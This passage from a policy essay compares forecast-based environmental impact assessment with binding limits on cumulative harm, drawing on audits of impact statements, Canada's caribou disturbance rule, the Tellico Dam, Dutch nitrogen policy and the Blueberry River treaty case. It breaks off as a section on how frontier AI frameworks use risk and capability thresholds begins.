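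The usual reply is that someone has to make the choice, and that setting a limit means making it once and in public. A forecast-based assessment involves the same choice every time someone calls an effect "significant". According to Horvath, that person is usually the developer or its consultant, although a public authority makes the final decision. Nelson argues that people should define unacceptable conditions before they consider any particular project, so that the project cannot influence the definition. Rules tend to come with committee debates and explanatory documents, which let outsiders see whose values shaped the rules. Nelson adds that a numerical limit leaves officials less discretion, and so gives powerful interests less opportunity to influence decisions.

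This is a good reply if the authority publishes its reasoning. If it publishes only the final figure, most people will never learn that the figure depends on a decision about 95% protection, and the objection stands. Access to the debate is also a problem. When the EPA was developing its pesticide restrictions, it posted its risk assessments online and debated each step in public. Fenske, who served on a scientific board advising the agency, praised this openness. But he also mentioned that pesticide manufacturers and farm industry representatives had hired many scientific experts to help them examine the smallest details. Few consumers could have done the same.

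The choice also needs to be revisited as scientific knowledge and public values change. Nelson wants the law to include a procedure for revising limits, but one difficult enough that limits do not simply rise as damage increases. Some subjects may not suit a numerical limit. For example, there is no agreed unit for the total environmental burden on a poor neighbourhood, so laws tend to use a test of whether the burden is disproportionate, which leaves much of the judgement to whoever applies them.

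### Good projects just over the line

A limit can also force an authority to refuse a valuable use. Suppose farms and factories take 68% of a stream's flow, the limit is 70%, and a town asks for 4% for household drinking water. That would bring the total to 72%, so the authority has to refuse, even if some of the farms grow crops that barely pay for themselves. An official working from a forecast could approve the request, as with the hospital by the lake.

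The authority may be able to help the town without breaking the limit. It could let the town pay a farmer to give up 2% of the flow, or require small cuts from everyone, much as the EPA reduced the amount of azinphos-methyl on apples without banning it. It could also have reserved some water for essential uses, but it would have had to turn away earlier applicants while the reserve sat unused. These options require either legal powers over existing users or foresight, and if the authority has neither, the town does not get the water.

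An exception for the town would be simpler, but if officials may exceed 70% whenever the benefits seem large enough, the limit is no longer binding and only prompts a closer review.

How much the refusal achieves depends on how the harm increases as the flow falls. If the fish decline gradually, moving from 68% to 72% will reduce their numbers only slightly, and refusing the town is hard to justify. If the population collapses soon after 70%, the town's 4% could destroy the whole fishery. The case for a rigid limit is much stronger when the harm is sudden and hard to reverse, if someone can tell roughly where the collapse begins.

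## Can forecasts and limits be checked? The environmental record

An estimate of where a collapse begins, like any other forecast, is only useful if it is roughly right. Researchers can test a forecast by comparing what the assessor predicted with what happened after the project was built. US federal agencies wrote 10,475 impact statements in the first decade of NEPA, but only a few researchers have made this comparison on a large sample.

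### What auditors found when they went back

Paul Culhane carried out the main American audit with Friesema and Beecher, and described it in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). They drew 150 impact statements at random from those filed between 1974 and 1978. They then picked 29 for fieldwork, favouring projects that had gone ahead early enough to have some years of results and were close enough together to visit cheaply. The projects included dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing.

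The statements contained 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter included a number, about two thirds were purely verbal, and only one included a numerical probability. The team then looked for evidence on 239 impacts. They had planned to compare trends statistically before and after each project, but the data were too patchy, and only 53% of the impacts had adequate numbers. For most of the rest, they relied on interviews and documents or recorded whether an agency had done what it promised. So they judged case by case how well the outcomes matched the forecasts.

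| How the outcome compared with the forecast | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close, or accurate on a reasonable reading | 69 | 29% |
| Not shown to be wrong, usually because the forecast was vague | 85 | 36% |
| Wrong in size, or doubtful in some other way | 65 | 27% |
| Clearly wrong, or harmful and not properly foreseen | 20 | 8% |

One forecast in the second row comes from the statement for a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, which predicted that local schools had "sufficient capacity" for the new pupils. The nearest school had shrunk from almost 600 pupils to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct whether the development sent it no pupils or doubled its size. The statement for a subdivision planned near a police firing range in Newington, Virginia, made a much bolder claim, that there was "no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range". In April 1983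 a few dozen stray bullets from a military police contingent hit several houses and yards, which clearly showed that the forecast was wrong.

Culhane deliberately used a double negative when he concluded that the forecasts were "not inaccurate". Few were demonstrably wrong, but fewer than a third were tolerably accurate. In interviews, his team found only three impacts that nobody had anticipated. This is reassuring, but interviews would probably miss a slow effect that nobody had measured.

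The Australian audit, Buckley's (1991) *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia*, was stricter and tested only quantified predictions that monitoring data could confirm or refute. Their average accuracy was 44%, with a standard error of 5 points. This figure measures how closely the predicted and actual numbers agreed, not the share of predictions that came true. Average accuracy was 33% where the impact was worse than expected and 53% for the rest. If accuracy is the smaller number divided by the larger, 33% corresponds to an impact about three times the forecast. The sample size is less certain, because the figure of 181 impact statements comes second-hand from *Who's assessing the assessments*, in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer.

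Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) carried out the best of the later audits, a British study titled *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*. They used site visits, interviews and documents to examine 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could test 488, and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate. They found only six impacts that the assessors had not predicted.

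These results conflict less than they appear to. The British figure of 79% excludes the 377 predictions that nobody could test. The accurate predictions make up 44% of all 865, and would make up 88% if every untestable prediction had also been right. "Nearly accurate" is also an easier standard to meet than Buckley's numerical comparison. Together, the audits suggest that assessors usually identify the right kinds of effect but are much less reliable about their size. Size matters most for cumulative harm, because a correct list of pollutants does not show whether the next project will push a lake past its tipping point.

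An average can also hide a group of projects where forecasts fail badly. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues, in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, reviewed impact statements for 70 large US mines and compared predictions with actual water quality at 24. The mines most likely to cause trouble were close to water and had rock prone to release acid or contaminants, and nearly all of these had water-quality problems. The campaign group Earthworks funded the work, according to a 2008 presentation by Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines*, so the choice of the 24 mines deserves careful scrutiny. But an assessor could have recognised these risk factors before a mine opened.

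The promised benefits need checking too, because officials weigh them against the damage. When engineers deepened a shipping channel near Boston, the economic case assumed that bigger tankers would use it. Instead, the number of deep-draught ships fell from 30–50 a year to 15–25 because their main customer, a power station, closed. Economic forecasts had the lowest average score of the four kinds in Culhane's audit, though not by much. In *Years late and millions short*, Collard, Dempsey and colleagues (2023) audited the economic benefits that assessments had predicted for coal mines in British Columbia. They noted that such benefits are rarely checked afterward, even though officials often say they outweigh harm to endangered species.

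### Why so many forecasts cannot be tested

Vague wording is the most avoidable reason that forecasts can't be checked. A prediction that traffic noise "could increase" is compatible with almost any outcome. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, published by EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, suggests one reason for such wording is that assessors may avoid stating their uncertainty in order to look confident and escape challenge. An honest range, such as an increase of 2 to 6 decibels, would tell the reader more and be easier to prove wrong.

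Even a precise forecast cannot be tested if nobody measures the result. Culhane's teams obtained only nine sets of numbers on biological impacts, the kind of harm people most expect environmental assessment to prevent. The agencies had not tracked these impacts, so they could not learn from their own mistakes either. Monitoring also tends to stop when funding ends. A research programme on the ecological effects of one Finnish road closed after six years for this reason.

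Projects also change after the forecast. If a developer builds 300 houses instead of the planned 500, the traffic forecast for 500 remains untested. Protective measures cause a similar problem. Suppose an assessor warns that silt from a new road will kill the trout in a stream, the developer digs a settling pond, and the trout survive. Either the warning was right and the pond worked, or the trout were never in danger. An auditor can tell which only if the assessor also predicted what would happen with the pond, or if there is a similar stream without one.

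A forecast alarming enough to make officials refuse a project can't be checked, because the project is never built. All 28 British projects had received planning permission. Audits of this kind can catch an optimistic forecast that helped a project get approved, but they provide almost no evidence of how often assessors are too pessimistic.

Cumulative forecasts are even harder to make and check than forecasts for single projects. A prediction that ten projects will together add 60 tonnes of phosphorus to a lake assumes that all ten are built. If four are never built, nobody can find out whether the total was right. The audits mostly tested predictions for single projects, so their results probably overstate the accuracy of cumulative forecasts.

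Culhane thought NEPA was meant to make officials think about consequences and expose their plans to public criticism. An unquantified remark about school places could serve that purpose well, he thought, and agencies should not write forecasts mainly for the convenience of auditors. This is a fair defence of the process, but it doesn't help an official who has to rely on a forecast to decide when to stop approving projects.

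### Checking that people kept to a limit

*Environmental auditing*, an audit of canals and other artificial waterways in Western Australia, checked whether developers had complied with their permit conditions and, separately, whether the predictions were accurate.

Rock blasting near Boston, in the same channel that the big tankers failed to use, is a good example. Because petroleum tanks stood on the shore, the US Army Corps of Engineers promised that no blast would shake the nearest building by more than 0.5 inches per second, a stricter standard than usual. A contractor measured the vibration over 36 days of blasting. Only three readings exceeded 0.23, and one of these reached 0.53. Culhane's team rounded that down to 0.5 and did not count it as a violation, so even this check needed a little judgement. But anyone with the right instrument could have repeated it without knowing how the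 Corps had planned the work.

Compliance would not have shown that 0.5 was the right limit. The contractor got a reading of 0.52 when a small child jumped on a carpeted floor in the same house. This suggests that the limit was cautious for the house, though it is weaker evidence that it was cautious for the tanks.

Checking compliance also achieves little if officials can excuse a breach. Clarke Murray and colleagues found that conclusions of significant harm were "exceedingly rare" in the British Columbia assessments where assessors explained away every exceedance.

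### The 65% rule for boreal caribou

Canada's guideline for boreal caribou shows both kinds of checking at a much larger scale. These caribou live at low density in the northern forest, where logging and oil exploration harm them mostly indirectly. Young growth on cleared land attracts moose and deer, which support more wolves. The wolves travel along roads and survey lines and kill more caribou calves. The harm is a typical cumulative effect because no single road does much of it.

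In a 2011 assessment of the caribou's critical habitat, federal scientists compared the number of calves per 100 cows in late winter with the percentage of the range that was disturbed, using 24 study areas across the country. The ratio of calves to cows fell almost linearly as disturbance increased, and disturbance accounted for about 70% of the variation.

To turn that line into a limit, the scientists assumed that 85% of adult females survive each year. At that rate, a herd needs about 29 calves per 100 cows to hold steady. They then estimated the chance that a herd would remain stable or grow over 20 years at any level of disturbance. The chance is about 90% when 10% of the range is disturbed, 60% at 35%, and 40% at 45%.

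In its 2012 recovery strategy, the federal government chose the middle figure. It set a minimum of 65% undisturbed habitat in each range and acknowledged that this left a 40% risk that a herd would not sustain itself. The risk rises with disturbance both above and below 65%, with no sharp change at that point, so the government had to choose how much risk to accept.

Disturbance is defined as any area burned within the past 40 years, plus any human feature visible on Landsat satellite images and a 500-metre strip around it. A road ten kilometres long and a few metres wide thus disturbs about ten square kilometres. A second road inside the same strip adds nothing to the total. Anyone with the images and mapping software can repeat the calculation, though narrow survey lines may not show up. A burned area counts as undisturbed again after 40 years, whether or not the caribou have returned.

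On that measure, many ranges were in breach from the start. In the Little Smoky range in Alberta, 95% of the land was disturbed in 2012. Under the strategy, provinces were to plan a gradual recovery for such places rather than comply at once, because forest takes decades to regrow. The strategy classified 14 of the 51 herds as self-sustaining and 26 as not. Another ten were as likely as not to be self-sustaining, and there was too little information to classify the last. Some herds have since come close to disappearing. By 2022 Quebec had moved the remaining animals of its Val-d'Or and Charlevoix herds into enclosures, and in 2024 the federal environment minister concluded that these two herds and a third, Pipmuacan, faced imminent threats to their recovery.

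The decline of herds in heavily disturbed ranges supports the general claim that disturbance is bad for caribou, but it is weak evidence that 65% is the right level. The federal judgement about which herds were self-sustaining relied partly on how disturbed their ranges were, so using it to confirm the guideline would be circular.

A proper test would need many herds whose ranges stayed close to the limit for a couple of decades. If 50 herds lived in ranges exactly 65% undisturbed, the guideline's own estimate implies that about 20 of them would fail to sustain themselves, so the fate of one herd can't show whether the limit is too lax or too strict. Wolf control makes outcomes even harder to interpret, because it can keep a herd going in heavily disturbed habitat. Alberta began killing wolves in the Little Smoky range in the winter of 2005–06, and the herd stopped declining although its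 habitat was almost entirely disturbed. Its survival therefore doesn't show how it would have fared without continual culling.

Scientists can still improve the estimate. Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Science to inform policy*, used more than twice as many study areas and found that human disturbance reduced calf numbers more than fire did. The original rule added the two together as if they were equally harmful. The difference matters most in northern Saskatchewan, where fire had disturbed more than half of one large range and people had disturbed very little. Better data led the federal government to lower the minimum there to 40% undisturbed habitat in 2020, eight years after the original strategy, while keeping it at 65% elsewhere.

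### Whether nature supplies a number

The caribou line has no sharp break. If most of nature behaves this way, regulators will often look for a point where damage suddenly accelerates when none exists.

The hydrologist Ziemer (1994) was an early sceptic of thresholds. *Cumulative effects assessment impact thresholds* begins with a dictionary definition of a threshold as the point at which an effect begins. This definition doesn't suit a forest stream well, because the first stretch of logging road already adds some silt and each further stretch adds more. Ziemer's remark about public alarm, which Duinker and Greig quoted, is consistent with this scepticism. Forest planners in the Pacific Northwest had been assuming that streamflow changed for the worse once 12% of a watershed's soil was compacted, a figure that specialists were already calling a myth in the 1980s.

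Groffman and colleagues (2006), in *Ecological Thresholds*, accepted that abrupt changes occur but explained why they are hard to analyse. Several factors, operating at different scales, usually control an ecosystem at once. A lake's response to phosphorus may depend on its depth, its fish and the weather that summer, so a threshold from one lake may be wrong for another.

*Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (Hillebrand and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers combined 36 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and covered more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming and added nutrients. If response thresholds were common and easy to see, effects should stay small up to some level of pressure and then jump. The researchers rarely found such a jump. Effects mostly grew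 gradually as the pressure increased, and they became more variable.

Hillebrand and colleagues then ran the same kind of search on simulated data in which they had planted thresholds. Fairly small random variation was enough to hide the thresholds. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because a search that misses known thresholds cannot show that real ecosystems lack them. Experiments that last only a few seasons may also end before a slow collapse begins. Response thresholds certainly exist in some places, since shallow lakes that turn suddenly from clear to murky are well documented. But the simulations support the researchers' practical conclusion that managers should not expect the data to reveal a safe level of pressure.

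Lade and colleagues objected in a 2021 reply that measured relationships between pressure and response can help define safe limits even when they contain no threshold. The caribou guideline is a good example. Federal scientists found a smooth relationship, the government chose an acceptable risk, and the two together produced a usable number.

The evidence may improve. According to the review *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most research on ecological tipping points still relies on models because long, reliable series of measurements are scarce, but much larger datasets have become available over the past decade.

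### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check a forecast for omissions, such as a mine upstream, as soon as it is published. They can check its accuracy only years later, and only if the forecast was specific and somebody kept measurements. Compliance with a limit on a measurable total is easier to check. A campaigner can add up the disturbed land in a caribou range from satellite images without relying on the logging company or the government.

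Checking the level of a limit is about as hard as checking a forecast, because the level comes from a forecast. Any error in the line through those 24 study areas, in the assumed survival of adult females, or in the treatment of fire carries into the caribou figure. The same error then affects nearly every range in the country, whereas errors in separate forecasts might partly cancel out, unless developers have pushed them all in the same direction. But independent scientists can give a single calculation far more attention than hundreds of separate impact statements, and a correction applies everywhere at once.

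An authority enforcing a limit can keep forecast errors from accumulating by measuring the actual load before each decision. In the lake example, the load starts at 60 tonnes and the limit is 90. Suppose each developer forecasts an extra 6 tonnes but adds 12, which is not a large error by the standards of Buckley's audit. If the authority only adds up the forecasts, it will approve five projects and believe the load is 90 tonnes when it is actually 120. If it measures the lake before each decision, it will approve three projects, find that the load has reached 96 tonnes, and stop. The load is then 6 tonnes over the limit instead of 30, because the authority still had to rely on the third developer's forecast when approving that project.

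Most of the benefit comes from measurement, which an authority could also do without setting a limit. Limits also lose their advantage when officials count predicted improvements as though they had already happened. The Dutch nitrogen programme did this when it allowed new pollution on the basis of reductions that were only forecast.

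## Do forecasts and limits survive politics? The environmental record

The Dutch government allowed more nitrogen pollution without waiting for existing levels to fall, because farmers and builders wanted permits and a delay would have cost them money. Most rules on cumulative harm come under this kind of pressure, because the few people they restrict care much more about the outcome than the many who benefit.

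This section covers the Dutch programme, US environmental review, a dam in Tennessee and gas drilling in British Columbia. All four cases ended up in court, which most decisions never do, so they can't show how often forecasts or limits fail. But court rulings and government documents record how each rule gave way or held.

### A duty to study, with no duty to refuse

The Supreme Court's *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, an undeveloped mountain in Washington State. The US Forest Service, which manages the land, compared five levels of development as part of its NEPA review. It recommended the second highest, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers at a time.

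The state's largest migratory deer herd, then more than 30,000 animals, winters in the valley below. The Forest Service expected the resort, and the houses and shops that would follow it, to shrink the herd by perhaps 15%. The state game department thought the loss could exceed 50% and would cost Washington businesses over $3 million a year in lost hunting trips. The Forest Service described both estimates in its impact statement and approved the permit.

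Smoke was a more typical cumulative problem. The resort itself would have had no measurable effect on air quality, but new households around it would burn wood, and the smoke would collect in the valley in still weather. Even without the resort, growth in the valley would violate state air standards unless somebody restricted stoves and traffic. The county could do that, but the Forest Service could only recommend it.

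An appeals court ruled that the Forest Service had to work out the protective measures before it issued a permit. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It said that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so the Forest Service could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected to lose every deer in the herd, provided it had studied the loss properly.

The Court also accepted an earlier change that had weakened forecasts. Federal rules once required a worst-case analysis when important information was missing. The Council on Environmental Quality replaced that requirement with a duty to summarise the credible evidence, after critics complained that worst-case analyses drew attention to highly speculative harms. Now that nobody has to include the worst case, a developer's choice of scenarios matters more.

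The justices expected publication of the study to put pressure on the agency and to warn local governments in time for them to act. They may have been right about the Methow Valley, where opponents kept fighting the project for years, partly over water rights, and nobody built the downhill resort. But the impact statement was only one obstacle, and the Forest Service had not treated the forecast as a reason to refuse the project.

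### Five years of changes to one definition

The duty to study cumulative effects was itself easy to remove.

| Year | What changed | Did federal regulations require agencies to study cumulative effects? |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | The Council issued regulations under an order from President Carter | Yes |
| 2020 | The Council narrowed the definition of "effects" under President Trump | No |
| 2022 | The Council restored the older definition under President Biden | Yes |
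| 2025 | Trump revoked Carter's order and the Council removed all its regulations | No |

According to the National Law Review's *Biden Revisions to the NEPA Regulations Now in Effect*, the 2020 rule also barred agencies from setting stricter requirements for themselves than those in the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations. The rule limited the study to effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the project. That test suits a pipe that poisons a stream, but not cumulative harm, to which no single project has a close connection. The Council's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations Revisions* (2022) restored provisions that agencies had followed for decades.

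Trump could undo the regulations in 2025 because they were based on Carter's order and not clearly on an Act of Congress. After he revoked the order, the Council on Environmental Quality concluded that it had no authority to keep regulations that bound other agencies. It received about 108,000 comments, around 90,000 of them form letters, and said none had changed its conclusion.

This weakness had been known since at least June 1989, when the Council's chairman told a Senate subcommittee, a month after the Methow Valley ruling, that regulations based only on an executive order were always open to challenge. He and the chairman of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, asked Congress to put the Council's authority to issue regulations into law. Congress amended NEPA in 2023 and wrote some of the Council's procedures into it, but did not add that authority.

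NEPA still requires agencies to study "reasonably foreseeable" effects. Scarlett (2025), then the Council's chief of staff, pointed out in a February memorandum, *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, that the Act never uses the term "cumulative effects". She told agencies to consider foreseeable effects whether or not anyone called them cumulative. On that reading, an agency might still have had to count the neighbouring mine.

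The Supreme Court then made it much easier to leave the mine out. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. According to Howe's *Supreme Court limits scope of environmental review*, the line would quadruple production at the state's largest oil and gas fields. The federal Surface Transportation Board published an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the railway. An appeals court threw out the approval because the Board had not studied the drilling at one end of the line and the refining at the other closely enough.

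All eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Five of them joined an opinion by Justice Kavanaugh, who held that courts should defer to an agency's decision on whether to analyse projects "separate in time or place" from its own. He argued that judges had turned a modest procedure into a means of delay. Agencies that feared lawsuits, he said, wrote ever longer statements, so fewer projects were finished and those that were cost more. Justice Sotomayor, writing for the other three, reasoned more narrowly that the Board had no power to reject a railway because of what others would do with its cargo, so it did not need to study those harms in more detail.

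Both arguments have some force. A 3,600-page study burdens the developer and the public, and much of it may have been written to satisfy judges. But if each agency studies only what it can forbid, no one studies the harm that no single agency can forbid. Paterson made this point about the Keystone XL pipeline.

In September 2025 Scarlett, by then the Council's chairman, replaced her earlier memorandum with one telling agencies that they need not analyse separate projects, or projects that a third party would have to start. An agency may still do so if it thinks this would help, but it must explain where it set the limits of its analysis. The memorandum also says that agencies may put their procedures in handbooks instead of regulations, because handbooks are quicker to change. Several had already done this. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Draft Template NEPA Rules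 Analysis* (2025) lists the Departments of Energy, Defense and the Interior among those replacing large parts of their regulations with guidance that they say lacks the force of law.

As of 2026, agencies must still prepare a statement, but they largely decide how much of the cumulative effect to include. The old rule meant expense and delay for developers and agencies, and they have gained from the change. The burden now falls on people downstream or downwind, who may not learn the combined effect until they experience it.

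### A fish, a dam and a committee

In the Methow Valley case, the Supreme Court contrasted NEPA with the Endangered Species Act of 1973, which requires every federal agency to ensure that nothing it authorises, funds or carries out is likely to jeopardise the survival of a listed species. The Act sets a binding limit on cumulative harm, because a species close to extinction has usually reached that point through many earlier losses, and the Act forbids the project that would make it extinct.

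The Tellico Dam in Tennessee was subject to both kinds of rule. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power and development agency, began building it on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. In 1972 a judge stopped the work because TVA had not prepared an impact statement, the forecast of impacts that NEPA requires. TVA prepared one, and the judge let the work resume in 1973, less than two years after stopping it.

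That same summer a biologist found the snail darter, a fish about three inches long, in the stretch of river that the dam would flood. As far as anyone knew, it lived nowhere else, because earlier dams had turned much of the region's free-flowing water into reservoirs. The government listed the fish as endangered in 1975, and a law student named Hiram Hill and others sued.

*TVA v. Hill* (1978) is an especially clear example of a court enforcing a binding limit. The Supreme Court voted six to three to stop the Tellico Dam to protect a fish, the snail darter, although the dam was almost finished and TVA had spent around $100 million on the project. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had meant to halt the trend towards extinction "whatever the cost", and that judges had no authority to weigh the fish against the money.

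Congress responded within months by amending the Act to create a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad", that could exempt a project if its benefits clearly outweighed those of saving the species and there was no reasonable alternative. A decision based on forecasts could now override the limit. In January 1979 the committee unanimously refused to exempt Tellico. Its economists had found that the dam was a poor investment even if they counted only the cost of finishing it.

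The dam's supporters in Congress then attached an exemption to a spending bill. The House passed the exemption in under a minute, and almost no one present knew what it contained. President Carter signed the bill in September 1979, and TVA closed the gates that November. The reservoir flooded the sites of Cherokee towns, along with farmland that TVA had taken from families who had not wanted to sell.

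The limit survived a court case and a committee's review of costs and benefits, but Congress then exempted one dam from it. Obeying the limit would have hurt mainly TVA and the local politicians who had promised jobs, and they knew exactly what they stood to lose. The people who would have gained from a free-flowing river were scattered, except for the displaced farmers and the Cherokee, who had little influence in Washington.

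But Congress exempted only Tellico and left the general duty in place. In its first fifteen years, the committee exempted only two proposals, a Wyoming dam and a group of timber sales in Oregon. In January 2025 Trump ordered the committee to meet at least four times a year to consider applications, which makes exemptions easier to seek but doesn't change the duty.

The snail darter survived. Biologists moved some to other rivers and found populations that nobody had known about, and the government took the fish off the endangered list in 2022. In 2025 geneticists argued that it had never been a separate species. The belief that one dam would wipe it out was therefore wrong, which again shows how hard it is to check whether a limit is set at the right level. But the Court had enforced the limit correctly on the evidence available in 1978.

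### Dutch nitrogen: permits on credit

Nitrogen compounds from manure, traffic and industry drift onto Dutch heaths, bogs and dunes, where they feed grasses and nettles that crowd out rarer plants. The EU's Habitats Directive, which binds every member state, lets an authority approve a project only if it is certain the project won't damage a protected site. Many Dutch sites were already receiving more nitrogen than they could tolerate, so a strict reading of the directive would have stopped most new barns and roads near them.

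In 2015 the government introduced a programme to get round this. The government forecast how far nitrogen deposition would fall as farms adopted cleaner methods and managers restored habitats, and immediately let new projects use part of the expected reduction.

In a hypothetical case, a heath receives 1,600 units of nitrogen a year and can tolerate 1,400. The government expects its measures to remove 200 units, so it lets farmers build barns that add 100. If the forecast is right, the heath ends up with 1,500 units, still too many but fewer than before. If the measures remove only 50, the heath ends up with 1,650, which is worse than if the government had done nothing, and the farmers have already built their barns.

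A small environmental group challenged the permits. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority may count a protective measure only if its benefits are certain at the time of the assessment. In May 2019 the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, applied that test and struck the programme down. About 18,000 construction and infrastructure projects stalled, according to a widely repeated estimate.

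Some of the people treated worst had followed the rules. Under the programme, businesses whose activities had a small effect could notify the authorities instead of getting a permit, and thousands of farmers and others had done so. After the ruling they were operating illegally. The government promised to legalise them but had no spare nitrogen allowance to give them.

In 2021 the Dutch parliament passed a law requiring that 40% of nitrogen-sensitive protected land receive no more nitrogen than it can tolerate by 2025, rising to 50% by 2030 and 74% by 2035. The next government wanted to reach 74% by 2030. In June 2022 it published a map of how much each area would have to cut its nitrogen emissions, which was as much as 95% near some protected sites. Farmers blocked motorways and food depots with tractors. In March 2023 a new farmers' party, the BBB, won the most votes in the provincial elections.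 In 2024 it joined a national government that cancelled most of a fund of about €24 billion meant to pay for the transition.

In January 2025, in a case brought by Greenpeace, a court in The Hague ordered the state to meet the 50% target by the end of 2030 and to protect the most vulnerable habitats first. It set a penalty of €10 million for failure. The government appealed and proposed replacing the deposition targets with emissions targets and moving the main deadline from 2030 to 2035. The coalition collapsed that summer, leaving the next government to deal with the problem.

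There is a reasonable case for emission targets, because farmers can control what leaves the barn but not where the wind takes it, and about a third of the nitrogen that lands on Dutch nature comes from abroad. Emission targets are also input limits, which officials find easier to apply, as with roads and moose. But damage to the heath depends on how much nitrogen lands on it. If ministers replace the measure and postpone the deadline in the same proposal, it is hard to tell how much of the change is better design and how much is retreat.

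### Blueberry River: a limit that began as a promise

The Blueberry River First Nations live in northeastern British Columbia, above one of Canada's largest gas fields. Their ancestors joined Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement in which the Crown promised they could keep hunting, fishing and trapping. The treaty also allowed the Crown to take up land for settlement, mining and other purposes. For over a century, officials took up land for one well, road or cutblock at a time.

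In *Yahey v. British Columbia* (2021), Justice Burke of the province's Supreme Court held that the combined effects of industrial development had breached the First Nations' treaty. Many separately permitted projects had left 85% of their claimed territory within 250 metres of an industrial disturbance by 2018. The judge found that the province had known of the First Nations' concerns for years. Its officials consulted on each project and usually approved it, but she found that they had no effective way to take cumulative effects into account.

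The judge ruled that the First Nations no longer had enough suitable land to exercise their rights in a meaningful way, and that the province could not keep authorising development that added to the breach. She did not set a number for how much disturbance the treaty permits. She suspended the prohibition for six months so that the two sides could negotiate. The province did not appeal.

In October 2021 they reached an interim agreement. It let 195 already approved projects go ahead and held back 20 in places that mattered most to the First Nations, and the province paid $65 million for restoration and cultural work. The full agreement followed in January 2023. It limits new disturbance from oil and gas to 750 hectares a year in the claim area, reduces logging and protects certain areas more strictly. The province also committed $200 million to a restoration fund.

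The claim area covers about 38,000 square kilometres, so 750 hectares is only about 0.02% of it. But the limit covers only new damage each year, so the total could keep rising even if companies always complied, unless restoration kept up. The agreement is less than four years old, and forest grows back so slowly that a few years of compliance provide little evidence about whether the hunting will recover.

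The burden falls on parties that can bear it. The provincial treasury funds the restoration and loses some royalties. Gas companies lose some freedom over where to drill, but they can still plan around a known allowance and use less land by drilling several wells from one site. Dutch farmers, by contrast, received a map showing a 95% cut when nobody had settled who would pay for it.

### Different ways of giving way

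An official can legally approve a project despite a forecast of harm, as the Forest Service did when it published the expected loss of deer and approved the resort. She can also legally narrow the forecast to leave out an awkward effect, as US agencies may now do with neighbouring projects. Narrowing is harder to notice because it leaves campaigners without a number to quote. Forecasts can still be useful, and the 2026 study of six large US projects found that the cumulative analysis gave grounds to refuse several of them. But what a forecast covers and whether it affects the decision depend heavily on who is in office.

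Politicians who want to escape a binding limit have to do something more definite. Congress exempted the Tellico dam, and Dutch ministers proposed a new measure and a later date. The earlier Dutch programme was subtler, keeping the limit on paper while letting projects rely on improvements that had not happened. Such moves usually leave a vote or a bill that opponents can attack, but the House vote on Tellico shows that a public record offers little protection if hardly anyone is paying attention.

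Limits also provoke a different kind of backlash than forecasts do. Forecasts cause delays spread over many projects, and it took decades of complaints to produce the ruling in *Seven County*. The burden of a limit can fall all at once, especially where officials have put off enforcing it. Dutch governments spent years avoiding small refusals near protected sites, and then had to ask for cuts large enough to bring a new party to power.

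Who had the power to change a rule better explains whether it lasted than court review alone does, because judges ruled on all four.

| Rule | Where it came from | Who could remove or suspend it |
|---|---|---|
| US duty to study cumulative effects | Regulations resting on a president's order | A later president |
| Species limit at Tellico | An Act of Congress | Congress |
| Dutch deposition targets | An Act of the Dutch parliament | The Dutch parliament |
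| Dutch duty to protect habitats | An EU directive | The EU, but not the Netherlands alone |
| Blueberry River's hunting and fishing rights | A treaty protected by Canada's constitution | Neither the province nor Ottawa by ordinary law, though courts accept some justified infringements |

In the first two cases, the people under pressure could change the rule, and did. Dutch ministers could rewrite their own targets but not the directive behind them, so judges kept sending them back to the same problem. British Columbia could not use legislation to escape the treaty, which gave it a strong reason to bargain. It is plausible that limits hold better when the people under pressure cannot change them, but four cases that differ in many other ways are too few to establish this.

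A rule that is very hard to change also has a drawback. If scientists had shown in 1978 that the snail darter was common, the government could have removed it from the endangered species list, and the limit would no longer have applied to the dam. The Netherlands can't adjust the directive so easily, even where Dutch scientists think a particular site is beyond saving. The safest rule would probably let limits change in response to new evidence but not to pressure from developers. That is difficult to write into law because developers can hire scientists to produce evidence in their favor.

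Trading can relieve some of the pressure on a limit. Dutch law let a developer buy out a farm and use the nitrogen that the farm no longer emitted, so land use could change without raising the limit. Schiphol airport bought farms for this purpose. But if a farmer with a permit for 200 cows keeps only 120 and sells the right to the other 80, the buyer adds nitrogen and the farmer removes none. In December 2024 the Council of State tightened the rules on a related practice, in which a business reused spare room in its own old permit. Trading keeps total emissions steady only if the authority counts what people actually emit, and holders of unused permits will object when it starts to do so.

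## How frontier AI frameworks use forecasts and limits

Dutch regulators could measure every farm's pollution in kilograms of nitrogen, but no such unit exists for the danger from an AI model. Developers and regulators therefore either estimate the danger, which involves a lot of guesswork, or set thresholds on something easier to measure.

### Thresholds for risk and thresholds for ability

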